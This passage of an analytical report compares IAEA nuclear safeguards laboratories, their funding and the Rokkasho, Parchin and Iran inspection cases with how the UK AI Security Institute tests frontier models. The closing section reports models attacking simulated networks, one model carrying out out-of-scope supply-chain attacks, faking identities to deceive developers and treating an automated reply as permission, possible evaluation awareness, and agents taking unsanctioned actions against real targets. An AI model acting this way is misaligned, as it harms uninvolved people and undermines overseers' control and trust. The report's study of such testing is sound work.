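The number of samples was a weaker reason for rebuilding. The IAEA had designed the old laboratory for up to 2,000 samples a year, and in 2015 it collected only 644 samples of nuclear material, according to its report to the General Conference. For swipe samples, however, the agency wanted a larger and more sensitive mass spectrometer to analyze particles and had nowhere to put it.

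Builders worked in stages so that chemists could keep analysing samples:

- In 2011 they finished an extension to the clean laboratory, which houses the new spectrometer.
- On 23 September 2013 the agency inaugurated the Nuclear Material Laboratory, according to a release that Kearney (2013) reposted.
- Over the next two years staff moved their work out of the old building, without interrupting analysis and without a safety or security incident.
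- In 2015 builders finished a new main gate and an office annex. The Nuclear Material Laboratory began provisional operation that December.

The agency's safety regulator approved the start of work, and the Austrian government acknowledged the approval. In the 1970s the laboratory waited years for a full Austrian licence, so the IAEA seems to have gained some control over its premises.

### What it cost and who gave the money

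At the ground-breaking, Amano set a target of €65.9 million for the rebuilding. When the Board reviewed the finished project, the IAEA put the cost at €77.16 million. *Revealing facts through science for nuclear verification* (Jawerth 2016), an article in the agency's magazine, gives around €80 million, probably the same sum rounded up.

The sources also differ on how the project's cost compared with its budget. The IAEA said the project finished "on time and on budget", while Kuno, Claude and colleagues, who worked at the agency, put it slightly under the approved budget. Both can be right if the approved budget was a little more than €77.16 million. But the final cost was 17% above Amano's target, which he had said would cover the laboratories' minimum needs and securing the site. Additions such as the office annex may explain some of the difference.

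Eighteen member states gave €56.08 million of the total, or 73%. That leaves €21.08 million to come from the agency's own funds. The IAEA had 167 members at the end of 2015, so about one in nine contributed.

Amano thanked the United States, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union, among others, according to the IAEA. Japan paid for the large mass spectrometer. It cost $5.3 million (€3.6 million), according to WikiLeaks' *cable 09UNVIEVIENNA567* (2009), a leaked message from US diplomats in Vienna. Austria provided extra land, and the province of Lower Austria built the road to the new main entrance.

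The agency took a risk by relying on donations. When Amano broke ground, he still had to raise about €22 million, a third of his target. If donors had lost interest, the IAEA could have been left with a half-finished laboratory and an old one it had already called inadequate.

It had little choice, because members approve very little money for construction. In 2026 the capital part of the regular budget is €6.0 million for the whole agency, including its work on medicine and reactor safety. At that rate the project would have used the entire capital budget for almost 13 years.

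### What the new laboratories can do

The IAEA reported that the time needed for a plutonium analysis fell from 55 days to 35, and for a uranium analysis from 20 days to 15. The Nuclear Material Laboratory would also increase capacity for nuclear material samples by more than 50%.

The largest gain was in particle analysis, where new equipment raised the number of particles analysts could measure per sample from about 5,000 to 60,000. The main benefit is that analysts are less likely to miss a rare particle, though the agency described the change as a tenfold increase in accuracy.

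Suppose that one uranium particle in 10,000 on a swipe is highly enriched and that the instrument picks particles at random. If it picks 5,000 particles, the expected number of highly enriched ones is 0.5, and the chance of finding none is e⁻⁰·⁵, or 61%. If the swipe carries enough particles for the instrument to pick 60,000, the expected number rises to 6, and the chance of finding none falls to e⁻⁶, or 0.2%.

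These are the agency's own figures from just after the project ended, and they cover only Seibersdorf, which handles at most a fifth of the swipes. Faster work there could not prevent the growing delays at the national laboratories.

### What they cost to run

The agency pays for routine analysis out of its regular budget, which consists mainly of the dues it assesses on each member. The table shows the safeguards part for 2026, from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The last column gives planned work that the agency can do only if it receives extra money.

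| Safeguards work in 2026 | Regular budget (€ million) | Planned but unfunded (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting and evaluating states | 68.6 | 1.4 |
| Inspection instruments | 25.0 | 8.7 |
| Computing and information security | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 | 1.6 |
| Information analysis | 14.4 | 5.2 |
| Analytical services (the laboratories) | 12.6 | 3.4 |
| Planning, methods and training | 9.5 | 7.0 |
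| Extra tasks in Iran and North Korea | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Special projects | 1.9 | 0 |
| Total | 171.4 | 40.2 |

The budget line for analytical services covers chemistry, sampling kits, shipping, coordinating the national laboratories and checking their quality. At about 1,000 samples a year, it comes to roughly €12,600 per sample, though the true cost is higher because governments pay for much of the analysis.

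€12.6 million can support only a small staff. In 2015 the whole agency had 2,497 staff and a regular budget of €352.1 million (IAEA 2016), or about €141,000 per person. At that rate, the money would support about 90 people, and prices have risen since.

The laboratories' budget has not risen with prices. Members agreed to "zero nominal growth" for 2026, meaning they pay the same number of euros as the year before. Analytical services therefore get €12.61 million a year from 2025 to 2027. The agency had asked for 3.8% more each year to cover rising costs. If its costs rise that fast, the 2027 budget will buy about 7% less than the 2025 budget. Meanwhile, the number of samples rose by about 11% between 2020–2021 and 2022–2023, and the IAEA expects further growth.

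Members disagree about how to fix this. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) warns that safeguards will probably need more money because the amount of nuclear material under inspection keeps growing, but EU members still accepted the 2027 budget. The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries that negotiates together with China, objected to a second year without the price adjustment. But in February it had also asked for the budget to reflect the equal importance of safeguards, safety and promoting nuclear technology.

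Safeguards already take 39% of the agency's operating budget, so a large increase for inspectors alone would be hard to agree on. Governments that want stronger safeguards can avoid that negotiation by giving money directly, which probably helps explain why donations paid for most of the new laboratories.

Gifts are easier to raise for a new building than for the costs that follow. If the new laboratories last 40 years, as the old one nearly did, they will have cost about €1.9 million a year to build. Running them for that long at the present level of spending would cost about €504 million, more than six times the price of the project.

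Equipment wears out faster than buildings, and an AI inspectorate's chips would probably wear out faster still. The IAEA estimates that it needs €93.2 million between 2026 and 2035 to replace important safeguards equipment. It needs €13.8 million for 2026–2027, none of which is funded. One of the most urgent items is a thermal ionisation mass spectrometer, which chemists use to measure plutonium by isotope dilution. The agency also needs €5.4 million in those two years for roads, utilities, security and other shared facilities at Seibersdorf, which is also unfunded.

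### Help through national support programmes

Much of the voluntary help comes through 24 member state support programmes, up from 21 in 2016. The European Commission and 23 states, including China, Russia and the United States, run these programmes.

UKNNL's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards* describes how Britain supports the agency's safeguards work. The IAEA proposes a task, and British officials compare it with what their laboratories can do and what the government wants, then accept or decline. Between April 2021 and March 2024, Britain gave more than £5 million in money and services for over 35 tasks. It provided sample analysis and training, helped pay for satellite images, and supplied three "cost-free experts", specialists whom a government provides to the agency for free.

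The IAEA's January 2026 list of priorities for donor support includes laboratory capacity, quality control and developing the ability to date uranium and plutonium in environmental samples. Dating plutonium exposed North Korea's false account, and a reliable way to date uranium particles might have settled some of the argument over Iran.

The IAEA also wants some states to become "sustaining donors" that commit money to a particular area, such as laboratories or training, for longer periods. This would make planning easier, since the laboratories have to pay for chemists and instruments every year. The agency is considering a fund through which private companies could give money, services or equipment. If nuclear companies contributed, they would be helping to pay for their own inspectors, which the present system largely avoids. The fund would support innovation projects, not inspections,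 but the agency would still need clear rules on whose money it accepts.

### When members pay late

Dues are more predictable than gifts only if governments pay them. The United States and China owe 45% of the budget, roughly $250 million a year, and have been paying late. In its statement, the European Union links the agency's repeated cash shortages to late and outstanding payments. A shortage in 2023 eased in 2024 when members paid up, but cash was short again by June 2026.

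The IAEA has little leverage over members that pay late. According to John Carlson and John Tilemann's *Korea Times* column *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, the only penalty is that members more than two years in arrears lose their votes in the agency's governing bodies. Governments have so far paid enough to avoid this. But if the United States and China each fell almost two years behind, they would keep their votes while together owing about 90% of a year's budget.

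The IAEA keeps a reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to cover such gaps. It has proposed increasing the fund to about €37 million, or one month of its regular budget, and the European Union supports this. If the two largest contributors paid nothing, a fund of that size would cover their share for a little over two months.

### What a government can gain by giving or withholding

Donors mainly gain influence over which parts of the agency grow. Japan's gift gave inspectors a better instrument for finding particles, which helps them in every country they visit. Other gifts are narrower, such as those for checking Iran's commitments under its 2015 nuclear agreement. In the 2026 budget, the IAEA planned €2.3 million of regular funding for this work and needed another €4.6 million from donors, so governments could decide whether two-thirds of it took place.

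The agency says its regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, but there are exceptions. Almost half of the €2.9 million it planned to spend on voluntary inspections in the five recognised nuclear powers in 2026 was unfunded, and one of its three inspection divisions had no regular-budget money for these inspections.

Donors can also gain commercially. UKNNL lists the promotion of British technology among the British programme's activities. A company may find it easier to sell its detector elsewhere if the agency adopts it. Government-paid experts also learn how the agency works, which is useful to their governments even if the experts never break confidentiality.

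Carlson and Tilemann, the latter a former chief of staff to two IAEA Directors General, warn that voluntary funding can give donors too much influence over the agency's priorities. They call the late payment of dues bullying. They trace donors' influence to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the main Western contributors, which began to push for frozen budgets across the United Nations system in the 1980s. Some of these governments then gave extra money to the programmes they liked, which let them keep dues low for everyone and still choose what to strengthen.

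Withholding dues reduces money for the whole agency. A government cannot use it to stop the IAEA from analysing one country's swipes without also hurting inspections it wants. Stopping a gift can be much more precise, because it can end a single project, remove an expert or leave a broken instrument without a replacement.

The ban on instructions from governments, the coding of samples and the use of reference materials make it harder to buy a false result. The agency also writes the task proposals, so a donor can decline a task but has less control over its content.

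These protections guard measurements much better than they guard the funding for them. A government that wanted to avoid an unwelcome result would find it easier to underfund a laboratory until it fell behind than to corrupt its chemists. Nobody would have to falsify anything, and it would be hard to tell whether the government was avoiding a result or was just reluctant to spend.

### The laboratories' share of the safeguards budget

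The IAEA spends €171.42 million from its regular budget on safeguards, of which €12.61 million, or 7.4%, goes to analytical services. That is about half of what it spends on inspection instruments and slightly less than the €12.8 million it spends on all verification in Iran. If donors paid for everything that is now unfunded, the laboratories' share would rise only to 7.6%.

The specialists who evaluate the measurements and material balances are in another part of the budget, which costs €4.0 million. Including them raises the share to 9.7%, and adding the cost of the new buildings, spread over 40 years, raises it to 10.7%.

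All these figures leave out what governments spend analysing samples for the agency in their own laboratories. Seibersdorf analyses a little over half of all samples. If the IAEA had to analyse the rest itself at the same average cost, its budget for analytical services would nearly double, to about 13% of the enlarged safeguards budget. The increase might be even larger, because most of the extra samples would be swipes, which require clean rooms and some of the agency's most expensive instruments.

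## Rokkasho, Parchin and Iran in 2026: when the inspected party controls the site

The IAEA's budget limits how many samples it can analyse, and the inspected party can affect whether it gets useful samples at all. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, IAEA staff measure samples inside the operator's complex. At Parchin, a military site near Tehran, the agency let Iranian staff take the samples by wiping surfaces. Since June 2025 it has had no access to the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed.

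### A laboratory inside the plant

Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) built the Rokkasho plant to separate plutonium from the spent fuel of Japan's power reactors. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) describes it as the most challenging plant the IAEA had faced. At full capacity it would separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, or 1,000 significant quantities. Governments had prepared for plants of this size at a forum that met from 1988 to 1992, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019).

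The IAEA and Japan have jointly run a safeguards laboratory at the Rokkasho plant since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. The main reason was the number of samples. At 8 kg of plutonium per accountability tank, the plant would fill 1,000 tanks a year, and taking one sample from each would produce as many samples as the IAEA now collects worldwide for all purposes. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, a conference paper, says shipping so many would be impractical, partly because of the work of preparing them for transport.

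Sending samples to Seibersdorf would also take too long. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, but a plutonium analysis at Seibersdorf takes 35 days, even in the new building. If Rokkasho ran for 50 weeks a year, about 800 kg of plutonium would pass through it in those 35 days. Euratom's inspectors faced the same problem at Sellafield and opened a laboratory there. Nuclear Engineering International reported that it could deliver results within 48 hours, during which about 46 kg would pass through a plant like Rokkasho.

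JNFL owns the plant, and the laboratory occupies rooms in one of its buildings. According to *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP* (2004), IAEA staff measure the samples there together with staff of Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), which carries out safeguards work for the Japanese government. They measure the concentrations and isotopes of uranium and plutonium in dissolved spent fuel and in the purified plutonium solution.

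One of their instruments, a hybrid K-edge densitometer, gives a quick result with little chemistry. It shines X-rays through the liquid, and uranium absorbs them much more strongly once their energy passes a certain threshold. If one solution lets through half as much just above the threshold as just below it, a solution with twice as much uranium lets through only a quarter. Plutonium is too scarce in spent fuel for this method to work well, so the instrument also records the X-rays that both elements give off and uses them to calculate the ratio of plutonium to uranium. For more precise results, the laboratory also has a mass spectrometer of the kind used for isotope dilution.

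### How far the results can be trusted

The joint laboratory is independent of JNFL but not of Japan, because government specialists help make the measurements. The Nuclear Material Control Center also shares cameras, seals and portable instruments with the IAEA, and analyses some samples in its own laboratory. This saves both sides money. But safeguards exist to catch governments as well as companies, so the IAEA must be able to show that a result is right without relying on its Japanese partners.

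The IAEA first has to know that the vial in the laboratory holds liquid from the right tank. The plant's own equipment draws the liquid and carries it to the laboratory, so inspectors need seals or sensors along the route, or someone watching it. These measures can reveal that a vial was switched, but not that the operator diluted the solution before it reached the sampling point.

The joint laboratory also needs reference material from Seibersdorf or another outside producer, because the comparison would not reveal an error in material that JNFL supplied to both laboratories.

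The IAEA can also send some of the samples to Seibersdorf for a second measurement. Suppose it sends one in 20, and chooses them only after the first result is on record. Someone could try to hide the loss of 8 kg by falsifying the laboratory's results to understate 20 tanks by 5% each. Seibersdorf would then have a 64% chance of re-measuring at least one of those tanks, and a 5% gap would be unmistakable. Re-measuring one in ten would raise the chance to 88%.

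The thief could instead understate 100 tanks by 1% each. Seibersdorf would then almost certainly re-measure some of them, but a 1% gap in a single sample would only raise suspicion. Re-measurement is therefore much better at exposing a few large lies than many small ones.

Inspectors also use some of the operator's equipment, such as the instruments that track liquid in the tanks. *Safeguards Lessons Learned* describes splitting the signal so that inspectors receive their own authenticated copy, which the operator cannot secretly alter in transit. A false reading from the sensor itself would still mislead both sides.

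The backup plan for the joint laboratory shows what it adds. If it broke down while the plant was running, the IAEA and Japan would use JNFL's laboratory, which JNFL designed to control the process and keep its accounts. The conference paper on this plan identifies authenticating samples and procedures as a difficulty. JNFL has opened its methods to outside review, and *Technical Review of Operator’s Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2014) describes a laboratory that handles thousands of samples. Such a review can establish that the methods are sound, but not that JNFL reported the true figure for a particular tank.

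Nobody has yet tested these arrangements at full production. Suzuki wrote in *Rokkasho Redux* that the plant was more than 25 years behind schedule, at a time when JNFL still hoped to finish it between April and September 2024. JNFL missed that date and moved its target to the financial year ending in March 2027. The plant has reprocessed spent fuel only in test runs, so the IAEA has had to keep a laboratory available for a workload that has not arrived. An inspectorate that builds a laboratory on an operator's site ties some of its capacity to the operator's timetable.

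Greenpeace's *Planning for failure* (2004) argued that safeguards at Rokkasho could not detect the diversion of large quantities of plutonium each year. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but the limits of material accounting support part of its argument, since an annual balance at a plant of this size would probably miss a loss of several significant quantities. The on-site laboratory's faster results help inspectors detect a sudden theft but are of little use when material is taken slowly.

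### Parchin, September 2015

IAEA staff work alongside the inspected state's staff at Rokkasho, but they watched Parchin from a distance. The IAEA suspected that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in a building there around 2000 to contain explosions in tests related to nuclear weapons. It asked for access in early 2012, but Iran refused. Satellite images then showed workers demolishing structures, removing soil and laying asphalt around the building.

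In July 2015, on the day Iran and six world powers concluded their nuclear agreement, Iran and the IAEA agreed a timetable for settling questions about past weapons work. A separate arrangement for Parchin was confidential, but under a draft that leaked in August, Iranian staff would take the swipes themselves.

On 20 September Yukiya Amano, then Director General, and his head of safeguards entered the building. It was empty and showed signs of recent renovation. The next day Amano confirmed that Iranian staff had taken the swipe samples. The samples then went to the IAEA for analysis.

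One critic, Olli Heinonen, who had led the agency's Iran investigation as head of safeguards, said he could think of no similar concession to any other country. A person taking a swipe makes small decisions that affect the result, such as how hard to press and whether to reach into a crack in the floor. An inspector looking for uranium tries to collect as much dust as possible, but an employee of the inspected state may have a reason to collect as little as they can. Critics also feared that other states would demand the same treatment.

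Amano replied that suggesting the IAEA had handed the inspection over to Iran was a misrepresentation. He said the samples came from places of interest to the agency, which had monitored the process and could confirm that the samples were authentic. He added that the IAEA sometimes let a state's representatives help with verification, under procedures that protected the result.

This defence works well against some kinds of cheating. If the agency chooses the places and records the swiping on video, Iranian staff cannot easily wipe a different wall. Sealing the bags makes it hard to swap the cloths afterwards. But the video doesn't show how much dust the cloth picked up, and a control swipe tests only whether the kit was clean.

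Iran's building work probably did more damage than its control of the swipe cloths, because no inspector could sample dust that workers had already carted away. But cleaning does not always remove everything. At Varamin, IAEA inspectors took the samples themselves and found uranium particles 16 years after Iran had cleaned out the site. A thorough search of Parchin by the agency's own inspectors might therefore have found more, so the critics had a point even though the site was already compromised.

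In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA reported that the samples contained two particles of natural uranium that seemed to have been chemically processed. It judged that these were too few to indicate that Iran had used nuclear material there. The particles could have been left behind after workers removed thousands of others, or someone could have carried them in on their boots.

Iran said it had used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The agency concluded that the samples and satellite images did not support this, and that Iran's work at the site since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened. In December 2015 the Board closed its inquiry into past weapons work without settling what Iran had done in the building. In 2016 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US officials thought the particles probably came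 from the old weapons programme, but the agency could not prove this.

### How the inspections in Iran stopped

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel began bombing some of those facilities on 13 June, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. The agency itself decided on this first halt, for safety reasons.

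Iran then made it hard for inspectors to return. On 2 July its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Director General Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution asking for more information about Iran's uranium.

After the attacks, Iran let IAEA inspectors visit 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, according to the agency's report of 27 February 2026. The other was a power plant in the early stages of construction with no nuclear material. But Iran had given the agency no access to any of the damaged facilities and no report on the material they had held.

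The next day the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped all field verification. It resumed only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, where inspectors worked from 1 to 3 June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspections at a power reactor are useful, but inspectors there cannot check enriched uranium stored hundreds of kilometres away.

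For a few weeks that summer a wider return of inspectors looked possible. On 17 June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that allowed for a final agreement in which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site, under IAEA supervision. A week later Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported Grossi's announcement that inspections would go ahead. But on 8 July President Trump declared the memorandum over. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the IAEA's 13 November report, says inspectors still got no access to a research reactor and a laboratory in Tehran, despite repeatedly giving notice of inspections there.

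### What the agency could no longer conclude

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60% enrichment, the total contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium, which is 25 kg of uranium-235. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports Grossi's similar estimate that Iran could build as many as 10 bombs if it chose to. He added that this did not mean Iran had one.

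The IAEA aims to verify highly enriched uranium often enough to detect a diversion within a month. By November 2026 it had not seen Iran's for about 17 months. It had also lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera images that lets inspectors say that a container still holds the uranium they measured earlier.

In his November report, Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no declared nuclear material, which is not a finding that Iran had diverted any. The agency could not say where the highly enriched uranium was, where the 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium that Iran had held as gas was, or whether Iran had stopped enriching. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the 60% uranium likely survived the 2025 strikes, and Iranian officials said enrichment had stopped because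 of the damage.

Satellite images can answer only some of these questions, because they can show a new roof or a lorry but not whether a cylinder inside the lorry contains uranium enriched to 5% or 60%. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based Arabic newspaper, Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities. The IAEA also saw vehicles moving regularly near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but could not tell what they were doing.

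The agency knows even less about a fourth enrichment plant, also at Isfahan. Iran told it about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled when Israel attacked. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it ever contained nuclear material. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant. Inspectors have no early swipe samples from it, so they have no record of the traces normal work there would leave.

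Delay may also make some questions permanently unanswerable. If inspectors return and find the cylinders intact, they can weigh them, measure their enrichment and send samples to Seibersdorf. But if they can recover only 400 kg of the 440.9 kg, the missing uranium would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost a significant quantity. Iran might say that the bombing had scattered it. Laboratory analysis of swipes from the rubble could confirm that uranium enriched to 60% had been there but, as in North Korea, could not show how much.

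### Who was to blame for the shutout

Iran argues that it cannot host normal inspections while the United States threatens to bomb the sites again. Its ambassador told the Board in November 2026 that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Israel attacked one day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, and the 2026 war began one day after the date of an IAEA report on Iran. The timing gives a government a reason to fear what inspectors might find, though it does not prove that the agency's findings caused the attacks.

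A US offer of $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work made this worse. Iran said the offer could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington, and Grossi replied that they would try to protect confidential information.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's statements that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). The United States had bombed the sites, which weakens these governments' standing to make their case, but two of their arguments are stronger than that standing suggests. Grossi has condemned attacks on nuclear facilities, and in February he told Iran that it could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats.

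The agency's legal position is sound, because the safeguards agreement has no clause that lets a state suspend it during a war. Iran's fears explain why it might insist on special procedures for the damaged sites, but not why it has sent no report on the uranium. Iran could say where the material is without admitting inspectors, although it might fear that disclosing the location would make the site a target.

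By the end of November neither side had changed its position. Iran's deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

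### Site, sample and instrument

The three cases differ in what the IAEA controlled:

| Case | Site | Sample | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokkasho | JNFL | The plant's equipment draws it, and the joint laboratory receives it | The IAEA shares it with Japan |
| Parchin | Iran's military | Iranian staff took it while the IAEA monitored them | The IAEA and its network |
| Damaged sites in Iran since June 2025 | Iran | None | The IAEA and its network, with nothing to measure |

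The IAEA had more control over the instruments at Parchin than at Rokkasho, but learned less. At Rokkasho it receives samples regularly and can compare them with each other, with the operator's accounts and with later measurements. At Parchin it could measure two particles very well, but it had only one set of swipes, from a building that Iran had spent years altering. An evaluator working inside an AI company would have an advantage similar to the IAEA's at Rokkasho, provided that the company kept supplying the right models.

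The IAEA's laboratories have been better since 2025 than they were during either of its earlier disputes with Iran, but they have added nothing to what the agency knows about the damaged sites because they have received no samples from them. One visit to the tunnels with portable instruments might help inspectors find the uranium, but spending more on the Seibersdorf laboratories would not.

The Board can still act without samples, by finding that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. It did so in June 2025 and June 2026. On 9 September 2026 it referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The referral increased the pressure on Iran to admit inspectors, but by the end of November they had visited only Bushehr.

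## Who tests frontier AI models today, and with whose access and computers

Governments and private organisations test the most capable AI models, but in most cases only because the developer has agreed to let them. Iran has signed an agreement that obliges it to admit inspectors to its nuclear sites, though it has kept them away from the damaged ones. Frontier developers have signed no comparable agreement with any international body.

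A test of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, usually runs on two sets of computers. The developer or its cloud supplier runs the model, and the tester runs the test environment, which may include a simulated network to attack, tools for the model and the software that scores it. Even a tester who controls the whole environment depends on the developer for the model, much as chemists at Seibersdorf depend on whoever draws the liquid from the tank.

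### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 out of a taskforce that had started with £100 million. By May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers in its technical team and had announced an office in San Francisco. It has since grown and also runs a grant programme for alignment research, which had £27 million from AISI and its partners by February 2026.

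AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model. At the end of 2025 it reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere had signed memoranda of understanding with the British government that included commitments to work with the institute. AISI also had a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and Microsoft agreed to work with it in May 2026. AISI chooses which models it wants to test, but the developer decides which version to supply and when. In October 2024 AISI wrote that it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best available.

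Through these voluntary arrangements, AISI gets access that ordinary customers do not. It tests models under what its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with some of their safety filters switched off.

AI Tech Connect, a news site, reports that AISI at first relied on connections that developers provided and a fairly small cluster of its own, then moved its work to Isambard-AI, a £225 million government supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. AISI's own list of updates does not mention the move, so the claim needs confirmation. Even if it is true, more computing power would not give AISI the weights of closed models.

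One AISI study, which AI Tech Connect links to the Bristol machine, used 270 scenarios to test whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company. All four were closed models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so they presumably ran on servers that their developers controlled. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulated the responses of the fictional company's software. AISI was therefore using an Anthropic product as part of its equipment for measuring Anthropic's models, which is like calibrating a spectrometer with reference material from the plant under inspection.

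### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

In April 2026 AISI tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, could break into computer systems. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of the expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which it had to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve any exercise at that level before April 2025.

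Real attacks require many such steps in a row, so AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. It took over the whole network in three of the ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

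The network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. After three successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, and testers might wrongly conclude that it could not do the task.

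AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development, and it finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. The improvement could be luck, since two models with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts each about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint was probably more capable, because it also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial network that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

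The developer's choice of version can therefore change the result as much as the operator's choice of tank. If Anthropic had supplied only the earlier checkpoint, AISI would have measured it correctly but underestimated Anthropic's later model. AISI also expected better results with more than 100 million tokens. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test is called elicitation, and a tester who runs out of money or time for it learns only a lower limit on that ability.

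### GPT-6 Astra without its cyber safeguards

On 28 September 2026 AISI reported on a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it had run before the model's release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the test ran in a simulation without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. AISI wanted to see whether the model would attack targets outside the scope of its task, particularly through supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install.

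GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. These percentages are consistent with 3 and 14 successes in 48 runs each. If AISI did run each model 48 times, the difference between Sol and Astra is unlikely to be due to chance alone. GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

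The model often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. This partly answers the objection that the reply was ambiguous and the test therefore exaggerated the problem.

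AISI considered the main limitation to be that the model might have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could bias the result in either direction. A model might behave better if it infers that someone is watching, or take more risks if it infers that the situation isn't real.

Testing a model without classifiers shows what it may try if its safeguards fail. It does not measure the risk from the version customers use, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block these attacks. Outsiders can run such tests only if the developer lets them use the model without its safeguards, so some of AISI's most useful tests are the ones that depend most on the developer's goodwill.

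### When the test environment is dangerous

AISI had its own incident two months before that report. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says only two of them involved its model.

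By OpenAI's account, AISI had told the agents which simulated networks to attack and named several systems as out of scope. It had also switched off the classifiers and connected the agents to the live internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. That made the test more realistic but also let the agents reach real targets. In the 2008 accident at Seibersdorf, plutonium contaminated a storage room but stayed inside the building. An AI test laboratory, by contrast, can harm people who have no connection to it, and the agency that runs it would be responsible.

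On 1 October AISI published an account of the security changes it had since made and the work that remained. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI kept internet access off when it tested two newer OpenAI models on a harder network called Zero Energy.

### Five months to build, five hours to break

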